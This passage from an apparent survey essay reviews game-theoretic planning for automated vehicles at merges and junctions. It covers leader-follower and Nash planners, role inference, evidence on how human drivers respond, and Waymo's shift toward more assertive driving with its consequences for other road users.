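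When three simulated drivers behaved exactly as modeled, the ego vehicle let the leaders pass and merged in front of the first follower. Liu and colleagues also tested drivers who followed a standard car-following model. In one run, none of these drivers meant to yield, but they all kept a gap of 1.5 seconds, and the ego vehicle classified one of them as a follower and merged safely in front. The estimated role therefore partly reflects how much room a driver leaves, regardless of intent, which may be good enough for merging.

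They then replaced the merging driver with the controller in 198 recorded merges on US Highway 101. It merged successfully in 193 (97.5%), ran out of lane in 4 and collided in 1. The other cars replayed their recorded motion and could not react. This made the test harder in one respect, because nobody would brake for the ego vehicle if it departed from what the original driver did. It was also easier in another, because a human had merged in each case and the other drivers may already have made room. The result is good evidence that the controller finds usable gaps, but it can't show whether drivers would open one for it. Each decision took 0.26 seconds on average on a desktop computer.

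Liu and colleagues assume that a driver keeps one role throughout the merge. Khan and Fridovich-Keil (2024), in *Leadership Inference for Multi-Agent Interactions*, allow the lead to change hands. They use a particle filter, which tracks many guesses at once:

1. Each guess, or particle, combines a possible state of the two cars with a possible leader, who may switch at any step with a fixed probability.
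2. The filter solves a feedback Stackelberg game for each particle and predicts where the cars will be next.
3. It compares the predictions with the measured positions, keeps the particles that fit and replaces those that don't.
4. The share of particles that have a given car as leader is the probability that this car leads.

When one simulated car overtook another on a two-way road, the filter first identified the car in front as the leader, then shifted towards the overtaking car as it passed. Khan and Fridovich-Keil point out that this matches common expectations about right of way, but they warn against reading aggression as leadership. A tailgater, for example, isn't leading if the driver in front slows down knowing that the tailgater won't risk a collision.

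The filter assumes that both cars' cost functions are known. This matters in the merge, where a follower with w = 3 and an ordinary driver who leads both brake by 0.4 when the ego vehicle chooses a = 0.4, so one observation can't distinguish them. The ego vehicle could distinguish them by then choosing a = 1, because the follower would brake by only 0.25, while a committed leader would still brake by 0.4. Probing can therefore reveal a driver's role as well as their type, if the driver gives the ego vehicle a second try.

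In the merge with continuous speeds, confusing an aggressive follower with a leader does little harm, since the ego vehicle's best choices in the two cases, 0.72 and 0.8, are close. The mistake is far more serious where one car has to go first, because an aggressive follower will still yield to a car that goes and a leader won't. Khan and Fridovich-Keil say it may take more work to show that a computer can infer costs and leadership together fast enough.

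The driver is also trying to predict what the ego vehicle will do. *When Should a Leader Act Suboptimally?* (2023) studies a leader that plays the same strategy in every encounter, against followers who estimate that strategy from how often it took each action before. In theory, the leader's best strategy may be to randomise, but followers who have seen only a few encounters will misjudge the proportions, and the leader can lose a lot. It may do better with a strategy that is slightly worse in theory but easier to infer. A fleet that merges consistently would have this advantage. Soltanian and Zhang, in *Peer-Aware Cost Estimation in Nonlinear General-Sum Dynamic Games*, consider the case where neither player knows the other's costs and both are learning.

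### An order set from outside

If somebody has the authority to rank the vehicles, they don't have to guess who leads. In *Who Plays First?*, Hu and colleagues look for the order of commitment that gives the group the lowest total cost. In the symmetrical merge, the total is 2.08 whichever car leads. If the ego vehicle is a lorry for which changing speed has three times the cost, the total is 2.63 when the lorry leads and 2.67 when the other driver does.

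That difference is tiny, but the number of possible orders grows quickly with the number of vehicles. The eight aircraft in Hu and colleagues' example can be ordered in 40,320 ways. Their algorithm, Branch and Play, is a form of branch and bound. It builds up partial orders and discards one when it can show that no way of completing it will beat the best order found so far. For each order it examines, the vehicles plan in turn, each taking into account the plans of those ahead of it. Hu and colleagues prove that when the vehicles affect one another only through a shared aim of avoiding collisions, a single pass through the order gives a local Stackelberg equilibrium. In their tests, the method found better orders than baselines such as first come, first served.

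The method needs a coordinator and cooperating vehicles. These conditions hold well enough at an airport or in a fleet of delivery trucks, and possibly at a future junction used only by automated cars, but not in a merge with a human driver.

### Races between cars with mismatched roles

Cinar and Laine measured what happens when nobody assigns the leader and follower roles. Two simulated cars raced on a straight road four metres wide, and each planned in one of four ways: assuming its rival would hold a constant velocity, looking for a Nash equilibrium, planning as leader, or planning as follower. Neither car had access to the other's planning method. Each of the 16 pairings ran from the same 2,000 random starts for up to 50 steps of a tenth of a second. A race ended early if a car left the road or the two collided.

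Each car's cost rose with its distance from the middle of the road, its control effort and its rival's speed advantage. Each cell in the table gives the average number of steps before a race ended, followed by the average running cost to the car named on the left, in thousandths. A lower cost is better.

| Car's method | Against constant velocity | Against Nash | Against leader | Against follower |
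|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 45.0; 1.8 | 39.6; 0.8 | 30.8; 13.5 | 42.1; −6.3 |
| Nash | 39.6; 0.8 | 39.8; 0.2 | 29.4; 10.2 | 44.3; −7.9 |
| Leader | 30.8; −11.5 | 29.4; −8.1 | 21.0; 1.2 | 34.5; −15.4 |
| Follower | 42.1; 7.8 | 44.3; 9.4 | 34.5; 17.3 | 47.5; 0.9 |

Leading gave a car the lowest running cost against every kind of rival, including another leader. When both cars led, however, neither gained a clear advantage over two Nash planners, and their races lasted about half as long (21.0 steps against 39.8). Races between two followers lasted longest, at 47.5 steps, with running costs about the same as for two Nash planners.

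Against a leader, leading does better than following, which is odd because a follower is supposed to make the best response. The likely reason is that the running cost does not penalize crashes. A car that wrongly assumes it is the leader plans to use space that it expects its rival to vacate, so it keeps its speed and its running cost stays low until the race ends. With a realistic penalty for collisions, leading would look much worse in that column.

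The merge with continuous speeds has the same pattern. With J_E = a² + (a − h − 2)² and J_H = h² + (a − h − 2)², a leader changes its speed by only 0.4 because it expects the other car to change by 0.8. If both lead, then a = 0.4 and h = −0.4, so the speed difference is 0.8 and J_E = J_H = 0.16 + 1.44 = 1.60. If both follow, each changes its speed by 0.8 to compensate for the change of only 0.4 it expects from the other.

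| Ego vehicle | Driver | Speed difference | Ego cost | Driver cost | Steps for the same pairing in the races |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leads | Leads | 0.8 | 1.60 | 1.60 | 21.0 |
| Leads | Follows | 1.2 | 0.80 | 1.28 | 34.5 |
| Nash | Nash | 1.33 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 39.8 |
| Follows | Follows | 1.6 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 47.5 |

The pairings rank in the same order in both columns. Two followers reach the joint optimum, but by mistake. This depends on the two cars' efforts adding up, so that slightly too much caution from both opens a wider gap. At a junction, where one car has to go first, caution from both produces a standstill, as happened when Kataria and colleagues made both of their small cars followers.

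The races exaggerate what would happen on a road, because each racing car gains by slowing its rival, the cars started close together, and ordinary drivers have more room and time. But the two leaders in Kataria and colleagues' study collided because of the same mistake, and they weren't racing.

### The case for planning as if both move at once

A planner that looks for a Nash equilibrium needs no leader, so it can't get the roles wrong. Two well-known solvers look for this equilibrium. iLQGames, which Fridovich-Keil and colleagues published in 2020, starts from a guess at both trajectories and approximates the cars' motion as linear and their costs as quadratic. It solves this simpler game exactly, moves the trajectories towards the solution and repeats. ALGAMES, by Le Cleac'h, Schwager and Manchester, handles hard limits such as road edges and minimum distances, using penalties and multipliers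 that it adjusts as it runs.

The merge shows how much there is to be said for them. The table gives the ego vehicle's cost when it uses the leader's plan or the Nash plan against four kinds of driver:

| The driver | Leader's plan, a = 0.4 | Nash plan, a = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the plan and best-responds | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Plays the Nash choice, h = −2/3 | 1.03 | 0.89 |
| Leads, h = −0.4 | 1.60 | 1.32 |
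| Doesn't react, h = 0 | 2.72 | 2.22 |

Leading lowers the ego vehicle's cost by 0.09 if the other driver follows and raises it by 0.28 if the other driver leads. If those were the only two possibilities, the ego vehicle would need to be at least 76% sure that the driver was a follower for the leader's plan to be worth choosing. The single speed reading in the earlier example gave 77%, which is barely enough. The threshold is higher if some drivers don't react at all. These costs also leave out collisions, which would count further against a plan that relies on the other driver.

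Nash planning also extends more easily to several cars. A Stackelberg planner must rank all the cars, and each extra rank nests another optimisation inside the others. Hu and colleagues point out that each added round of decisions moves the problem up a level in the standard classification of computational difficulty. Kataria and colleagues cite an earlier comparison at junctions in which Nash games that included all the cars seemed more robust than pairwise games when someone broke the traffic rules, but took longer to compute.

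The main objection to an open-loop Nash game is that no player can plan to influence another, because the influence term is missing. Such a planner will adjust to a driver who brakes, but it can't edge towards the lane marking to make the driver brake, or plan a test of whether the driver is attentive. Cinar and Laine note that a racing car that plans this way can't discover blocking. In their races, Nash planners were also easy to exploit, with an objective value (lower is better) of 10.2 against a leader, compared with 0.2 against each other.

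Simultaneous play doesn't always avoid the question of who goes first, either. In the two-choice merge, if each car's planner chooses the equilibrium that favors its own car, the cars crash, as they would if both planned as leaders. Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *Inference-Based Strategy Alignment for General-Sum Differential Games*, address this by having a player infer which strategies the others are following and align its own with them. The car then has to estimate an equilibrium from observed motion, which seems no easier than estimating a role.

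The objection about influence applies fully to ALGAMES, which solves open-loop games, but only partly to iLQGames, which Khan and Fridovich-Keil describe as a solver for feedback Nash games. In a feedback game, a car can change what the driver does next by changing the situation the driver will face.

Suppose that in the merge, the ego vehicle changes speed in the first half second and the driver in the next. The open-loop Nash solution is still a = 2/3 and h = −2/3. In the feedback Nash solution, the driver sees the ego vehicle's new speed and responds with h = (a − 2)/2. The ego vehicle anticipates this response and chooses a = 0.4, so the feedback Nash solution is the same as the Stackelberg solution. The ego vehicle leads because it acts first and the driver can see its action, even though no one assigned it the role of leader.

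If both cars can act at every step, as in a feedback equilibrium, each has some influence over the other's next move and neither has the whole advantage. That seems closer to real merging than a fixed leader or two plans fixed in advance, each made without seeing the other. Cinar and Laine call feedback equilibria "extremely challenging to solve for", doubt that the benefit is clear, and left them out of the races. A feedback planner also still needs a model of how the driver will react to each new situation, and it will be wrong about drivers who react late or not at all.

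## Do human drivers behave as followers? Evidence from 2018 to 2026

A leader-follower planner assumes three things about the other driver: that they react to the ego vehicle's plan, that they react by minimising a cost function that stays the same between encounters, and that they let the ego vehicle lead. A driver can satisfy one of these assumptions without satisfying the others. Someone who brakes whenever a neighbouring car signals is reacting, but probably not minimising a cost function. Someone who holds speed at a merge because the other car usually backs off is leading, even though they may be minimising a cost function very well.

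### A learned driver put back on the highway

Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021), in *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, used real traffic to test the kind of driver model that Sadigh and colleagues use. Their data came from highD, a set of drone videos of German highways whose drivers did not know they were being filmed. They extracted 5,581 lane changes to the left. They excluded lane changes to the right because German drivers must return to the right-hand lane when it is free, and the model's cost function has no term for that rule.

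For each lane change, they used Levine and Koltun's formula to estimate the weights that best explained it. They then put a simulated driver with those weights in the real driver's starting position and let it minimise its cost. The test was easy because the weights had been fitted to the same lane change and the simulated driver knew in advance where every neighbouring car would go, much as a Stackelberg follower is supposed to know the leader's plan.

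Only 40.2% of the simulated drivers changed lane. Another 26.7% hit a car, 18.1% stayed behind the car ahead and 15.0% left the road. These percentages cover the 3,279 lane changes for which the estimation found usable weights. It found none for the other 2,302. In 97% of those, the search seems to have been moving toward a weight that rewarded drivers for departing from their desired speed, which can make the formula take the logarithm of a negative number. If all 2,302 count as failures, the model reproduced 24% of the lane changes.

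The simulated drivers that did change lane left less of a safety margin than people do. When people crossed the lane marking, they were typically about 5 seconds from hitting the car ahead if neither changed speed, compared with about 2 seconds for the simulated drivers.

Siebinga and colleagues traced many of the collisions to the shape of the collision term, which the designer fixes in advance. The term penalizes the area beside another car, so when a real driver moves into a gap there, the estimation can fit the move only by giving the term a low weight. The simulated driver uses this low weight but still gains nothing by entering the penalized area, so it stays in its lane and hits the car ahead.

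The planning horizon was also only five video frames, or a fifth of a second, in which a car at these speeds travels about 6 metres. A driver who moves into a slow, crowded left lane to get past a lorry farther ahead gains nothing within that distance. A longer horizon might have helped, but they did not try one.

A collision weight that is too low also affects the leader's plan. The collision term is the only part of this driver's cost that depends on the ego vehicle, so the planner underestimates how much the driver will respond. Suppose the driver's cost in the merge with continuous speeds is h² + c(a − h − 2)², where c is 1 but the planner has learned 0.25. The planner predicts that the driver will make up a fifth of the shortfall 2 − a, when the driver would make up half. It therefore chooses a = 0.78 instead of 0.4, which raises its cost from 0.80 to 0.98.

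That mistake makes the car do more than it needs to. Predicting the wrong manoeuvre is more dangerous. If the car accelerates because its planner predicts that a neighbouring driver will stay in lane, and the driver moves over, the two cars may collide. Siebinga and colleagues did not run a planner with this model, so their results don't show how many such errors replanning would correct.

The failures are evidence against this set of features over this horizon, but they can't refute the general idea that drivers minimise a cost, because some cost function will fit any behaviour after the fact. A planner needs a cost function that also predicts what the driver will do when the ego vehicle does something new, and this one could not reliably reproduce what the driver had just done. Siebinga and colleagues suggest replacing distance in the collision term with time to collision, which human-factors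 research has found that drivers respond to.

### People facing cars that yield and cars that don't

The highway recordings contain no automated car, so they can't show how people treat one. In the ten-person simulator study from 2016, people did react to the car, but the experimenters had rewarded the car for causing those reactions. Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025), in *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, point out that researchers still test most interaction-aware planners on simulated drivers or on recorded cars that cannot react. When they do test on people, they often report only a few example encounters.

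Scarì and colleagues had people merge on a simulated highway with a car running Sadigh and colleagues' planner, and used merges between two people as the baseline. They measured whether the merge succeeded, along with three things a planner's own cost function would not measure: how safe people felt, how hard they had to work, and how aggressive or predictable they found the other car. They report that these measures together showed important differences in drivers' experience.

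In *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps*, Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues (2026) analysed a larger experiment in which 50 people drove in virtual reality through a four-way junction with yield signs. The automated car matched its approach speed to the person's so that both arrived at about the same time. One version of the car always yielded, one never did, and a responsive version decided when to go using a neural network trained on encounters between human drivers.

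Adding up the trials in their tables gives the number in which the person crossed first:

| Automated car | Car had right of way | Person had right of way | Right of way unclear | All trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never yields | 3 of 71 (4%) | 4 of 74 (5%) | 3 of 50 (6%) | 10 of 195 (5%) |
| Responsive | 34 of 75 (45%) | 52 of 75 (69%) | 30 of 50 (60%) | 116 of 200 (58%) |
| Always yields | 54 of 75 (72%) | 61 of 75 (81%) | 36 of 49 (73%) | 151 of 199 (76%) |

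The totals partly reflect the design, since a car that never yields will usually go first. The effect of right of way is more informative. People went first much more often when they had right of way if the car was responsive, but right of way made almost no difference if the car never yielded. In that case, people with right of way still gave way in 70 of 74 trials. The two-choice merge predicts this behaviour when the leader has committed to going.

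However, giving way to a car that won't stop is weak evidence of following in the full Stackelberg sense. A driver who best-responds to the car's plan would give way, but so would one who waits whenever a crash looks possible, like the cautious follower in Liu and colleagues' model. People also let the always-yielding car cross first in about a quarter of trials, so a planner that expects every driver to go as soon as the car yields would often be wrong.

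Broaddus and colleagues then estimated how people's acceleration depended on the positions of both cars, without assuming that anyone was minimising a cost. Their formula, called a response map, is a weighted sum of the positions over a three-second window that ends half a second before the response, to allow for reaction time. They fitted a separate map for each combination of scenario, type of car and order of crossing that had enough trials.

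Of the 31 maps, 19 showed the expected pattern, in which the person brakes as the car enters the junction, waits, and accelerates once the way is clear. All 31 had a mean squared error below 1, compared with a possible maximum of 4. That threshold is easy to meet because acceleration was scaled to run from −1 to 1, so the error of a map that always predicted zero would also never exceed 1.

The maps differed between types of car. In one scenario where the person had the right of way but the car went first, people braked when the always-yielding or responsive car was close. With the car that never yielded, they accelerated, apparently because it would soon be out of the way. People may have been responding to what they expected the car to do as well as to where it was. But linear approximations can differ between two sets of encounters even if people follow the same nonlinear rule in both.

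Either explanation is a problem for a planner whose driver model was trained on how people drive around polite cars. If the operator makes the cars more assertive, the planner will be using the model in situations missing from its training data, and people may also change what they expect from the cars.

None of these experiments shows whether a driver responds to the car's plan or only to its motion so far. An experimenter could test this by giving the car two plans that are identical for the first second and then differ. A Stackelberg follower may respond differently to the two plans within that first second, but a real driver cannot, because the car's motion is still the same under both.

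### Who changes speed first

In most of these encounters, software controlled one of the cars, but *General-purpose LLMs as Models of Human Driver Behavior* (2026) draws on an experiment in which two people approached a merge point in a shared simulator. They could only accelerate or brake, neither had the right of way, and they could not talk, so they had to settle who went first through their cars' motion. When both drivers are human, the one who changes speed first may not be the leader.

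In August 2026, Li and colleagues, in *Choose Your Game Wisely*, measured how often one driver does change speed first. They used 11,879 interactions from six datasets recorded on highways, city streets, junctions and roundabouts. They selected the interactions in three steps:

1. Find pairs of vehicles whose paths suggest that one is following the other, merging into its lane or crossing its path.
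2. For merging and crossing, keep pairs that reach the shared space within a second of each other.
3. Keep a pair only if at least one vehicle's speed departs from a constant speed by much more than that vehicle's usual variation.

Li and colleagues then timed each vehicle's first change. A change begins when the vehicle's speed differs from the expected speed, which allows for bends and stop lines, by more than 0.3 metres per second for at least 400 milliseconds. They called an event concurrent if all the changes by the two vehicles fell within 400 milliseconds, and sequential if one vehicle clearly changed before the other. The ranges below give the lowest and highest values across the datasets.

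| Interaction | Events | Concurrent | Sequential | Only one vehicle changed | Sequential events with stable order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following | 6,313 | 45–52% | 41–55% | 0–7% | 80–100% |
| Merging | 3,296 | 44–59% | 34–48% | 1–9% | 81–97% |
| Crossing | 2,270 | 34–55% | 34–53% | 3–13% | 83–96% |

Across all three types, concurrent changes made up 34% to 59% of events and sequential ones 34% to 55%. Following and crossing therefore also show the mixed timing found in merges. The 55% sequential share and the 100% for stable order both come from a junction dataset with only 12 following events, so neither figure is reliable.

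The stable order gives only limited support for a fixed leader, because Li and colleagues count an order as stable if it reverses fewer than twice, which allows one reversal. The median event also lasts only 2.2 to 3.5 seconds, depending on the dataset. That leaves little time for the lead to switch back and forth if each change has to last 0.4 seconds to count.

They also looked for a response, meaning a new and sustained change by one vehicle within two seconds of the other's. They found one in 41.4% of assessable pairs, averaged equally over the datasets. A pair was assessable if the second vehicle either responded or had already changed speed before the first vehicle did. The percentage excludes pairs in which the second vehicle did neither, so it is not the chance that a driver reacts. If 41 vehicles responded, 59 had already changed speed and another 100 did neither, the published figure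 would still be 41%, although only 41 of 200 vehicles responded.

The way the paper counts pairs may also lower the figure. Its definitions treat each pair as having two directions. If car A brakes and car B responds, A to B counts as a response, but B to A counts as a case where the target had already changed. Counting both directions would keep the figure at or below about 50% even if every driver responded. The figures for all six datasets are below 50%, from 27.1% for Waymo's to 47.6% for highD. But elsewhere the paper describes the vehicle that changes first as the only source, so it isn't certain that both directions count.

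About 64% of the responses began within 400 milliseconds of the first vehicle's change, which is quicker than the half-second reaction time that Broaddus and colleagues assume. Some of these drivers were probably responding to an earlier cue, such as an indicator or a drift towards the lane marking.

Others may look quicker than they were because gentle braking takes longer to detect. A car that brakes at 1 metre per second squared takes 0.3 seconds to pass the threshold of 0.3 metres per second, while one that brakes at 3 takes only 0.1. If the first driver brakes at 1 and the second starts braking at 3 half a second later, the measured delay is only 0.3 seconds, and Li and colleagues' method would class the leader and follower as concurrent.

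Even perfectly timed recordings would not show who decided first. A driver in the main lane may see an indicator and brake a second before the merging car speeds up. The recording then shows the main-lane driver changing speed first, although that driver was responding to the other's plan. A lorry that leads by holding its speed may show no change. Two drivers may also brake in turn for the same queue ahead without either affecting the other.

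Timing is equally weak evidence of what a driver was optimising, because a reluctant follower and a driver trying to lead can brake by the same amount.

### Cars known to yield

Drivers may also learn from earlier encounters that an automated car will give way. Millard-Ball (2018), in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, analysed this with the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), a summary of the argument, observes that pedestrians usually give way to cars even when the pedestrians have the right of way, because they have far more to lose and the driver might be drunk or not looking. An automated car is never drunk, always looking and programmed to stop, so pedestrians can step out whenever it has room to brake.

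Millard-Ball expected cyclists to ride in front of cautious automated cars, and these cars to cut in front of one another, relying on the car behind to brake. People would also gain by appearing unpredictable, since a cautious car slows down for anyone who might step out. Automated cars would then be so slow in a dense city that some passengers would prefer to walk.

In the two-choice merge, a little doubt is enough to prevent this. If the ego vehicle goes with probability q, the driver does better to yield once q exceeds 3/13, or 23%. With a crash payoff of −1,000 instead of −10, q only has to exceed 0.3%, or about one encounter in 330.

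This q is the probability that the car will keep going even if the driver does too, so it is zero for a car that always brakes when the driver keeps going, no matter how assertively the car sets off. Drivers could still have some doubt that such a car will brake if they are unsure whether it has noticed them, but no operator would want to advertise that its cars might not notice other drivers.

### Robotaxis that stopped waiting

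Cars from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, used to be the most polite on San Francisco's roads, according to Bindley's Wall Street Journal article *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025). Bindley explained in NPR's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025) that when a Waymo and another car reached a four-way stop together, the Waymo would always let the other go. By late 2025, a Waymo that got there first was more likely to take its turn.

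Waymo made this change deliberately. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management, told Bindley that Waymo had been trying to make the cars "confidently assertive" and needed this to expand in San Francisco's busy traffic. Ludwick also said that overly passive cars disrupt traffic. David Margines, another product director, had earlier told the San Francisco Chronicle that "being an assertive driver means that you're more predictable". According to SFist (2025), which reported the interview, Waymo said its data showed that the changes had made the cars safer, but SFist had not seen the data.

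Neither executive said that other drivers had been exploiting the cars or described how the software plans. A car can be assertive because it leads in a Stackelberg game, because its engineers lowered a penalty, or because it learned from more assertive drivers. We can't tell from the executives' statements which of these explanations applies.

The accounts of drivers exploiting automated vehicles are anecdotal. InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos. It’s Not Just Her* describes a TikTok video in which Riley Rojas explains that she goes ahead of Waymos at stop signs, even out of turn, because she is sure the car will stop. Her reasoning is almost the same as Millard-Ball's argument, though she presumably reached it through her own driving. The same article quotes other people in Austin who complain that Waymos run stop signs, so the cars don't have a settled reputation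 for caution.

Pedestrians haven't been able to rely on it either. Ionescu (2024), in *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians*, reports that Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post columnist, recorded more than a dozen Waymos driving past while he was trying to use a marked crosswalk in San Francisco. In Millard-Ball's model, pedestrians can cross at will only if the car treats them as having stepped out, but these cars apparently didn't wait to see whether Fowler would.

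Crash records show more broadly how the cars fare, but not how often people take advantage of them. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 crashes of driverless Waymos between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle rear-ended the Waymo, including six in which the Waymo was yielding. Where Waymo's driving may have contributed, the error was almost always too much caution, such as stopping in the wrong place. In one case, an SUV driver cut off a Waymo, waited for it to stop and reversed into it twice.

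Crash records miss drivers who cut in front of a car that brakes in time. Drivers also hit ordinary cars from behind, and the review gives no rate for comparison. A proper measurement would compare how often people go out of turn against robotaxis and against ordinary cars at the same junctions, but none of these reports includes one.

Waymo's public statements may both strengthen and weaken its cars' credibility. Telling newspapers that the cars are now assertive helps build the kind of reputation that Schelling thought a party with many negotiations would find worth defending, and a Waymo is easy to recognise. But Waymo also publishes figures for more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, showing 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. A driver who believes those figures has good reason to think the car will brake.

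### Who pays for the braking

In the merge with continuous speeds, leading raised the driver's cost more than four times as much as it lowered the ego vehicle's, compared with the Nash outcome. Even the predict-then-plan car produced a lower combined cost than the leader (1.75 against 2.08). The passenger gets a quicker merge and the operator can complete more trips, but the driver who braked is not the operator's customer.

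A merge can also delay cars further back, because when one driver brakes in dense traffic, the drivers behind usually have to brake too. If a merge saves a passenger three seconds but delays each of five cars by one second, total travel time rises by two seconds. A two-car model leaves out four of those five cars, even if it includes a courtesy term for the nearest driver.

Caution has a similar problem. One of Bindley's interviewees once sat in a Waymo for several minutes behind a double-parked car, and anyone behind the Waymo had to wait or go round it. The consequences can be worse than delay. In October 2025 a Waymo that was not cleared for freeways stopped in the right lane of US 101 near San Francisco. According to Understanding AI, no vehicle hit the Waymo, but an SUV trying to get round it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Ludwick's argument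 that passive cars are disruptive therefore has some force, and an operator could reasonably make its cars more assertive for the sake of other drivers.

Whether it is unfair to make someone brake also depends on who had priority. At a four-way stop, a robotaxi that arrives first and takes its turn imposes nothing on the driver who waits, even though that driver used to get to go first. When a car merges from a slip road, the driver in the main lane normally has priority, so a car that plans on that driver braking takes that priority away. The 2016 planner's cost function does not account for who has priority.

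Operators' safety figures don't establish whether human drivers behave as followers, because they count crashes and not the braking that prevented them. SFist (2026) describes a CNN investigation that found close calls with pedestrians and cyclists, and new problems for city agencies and emergency services, despite Waymo's record on serious crashes. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* reports that in November 2026 California banned the company's robotaxis from its freeways and Waymo recalled its software. The recall concerned closed freeway lanes and junctions where police direct traffic, so it is poor evidence for or against assertive merging.

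Under a California statute due to take effect in summer 2026, police can issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer when a driverless car commits a traffic violation. The manufacturer must report the incident to the state within 72 hours, or 24 hours in serious cases, and the state can use the record to revoke the manufacturer's permit (Motor1, 2026). A legal merge that makes someone brake hard would presumably not lead to a notice. The operator or a new rule would have to cap such braking, for example at the 2 metres per second squared that Burger and colleagues tried in simulation.
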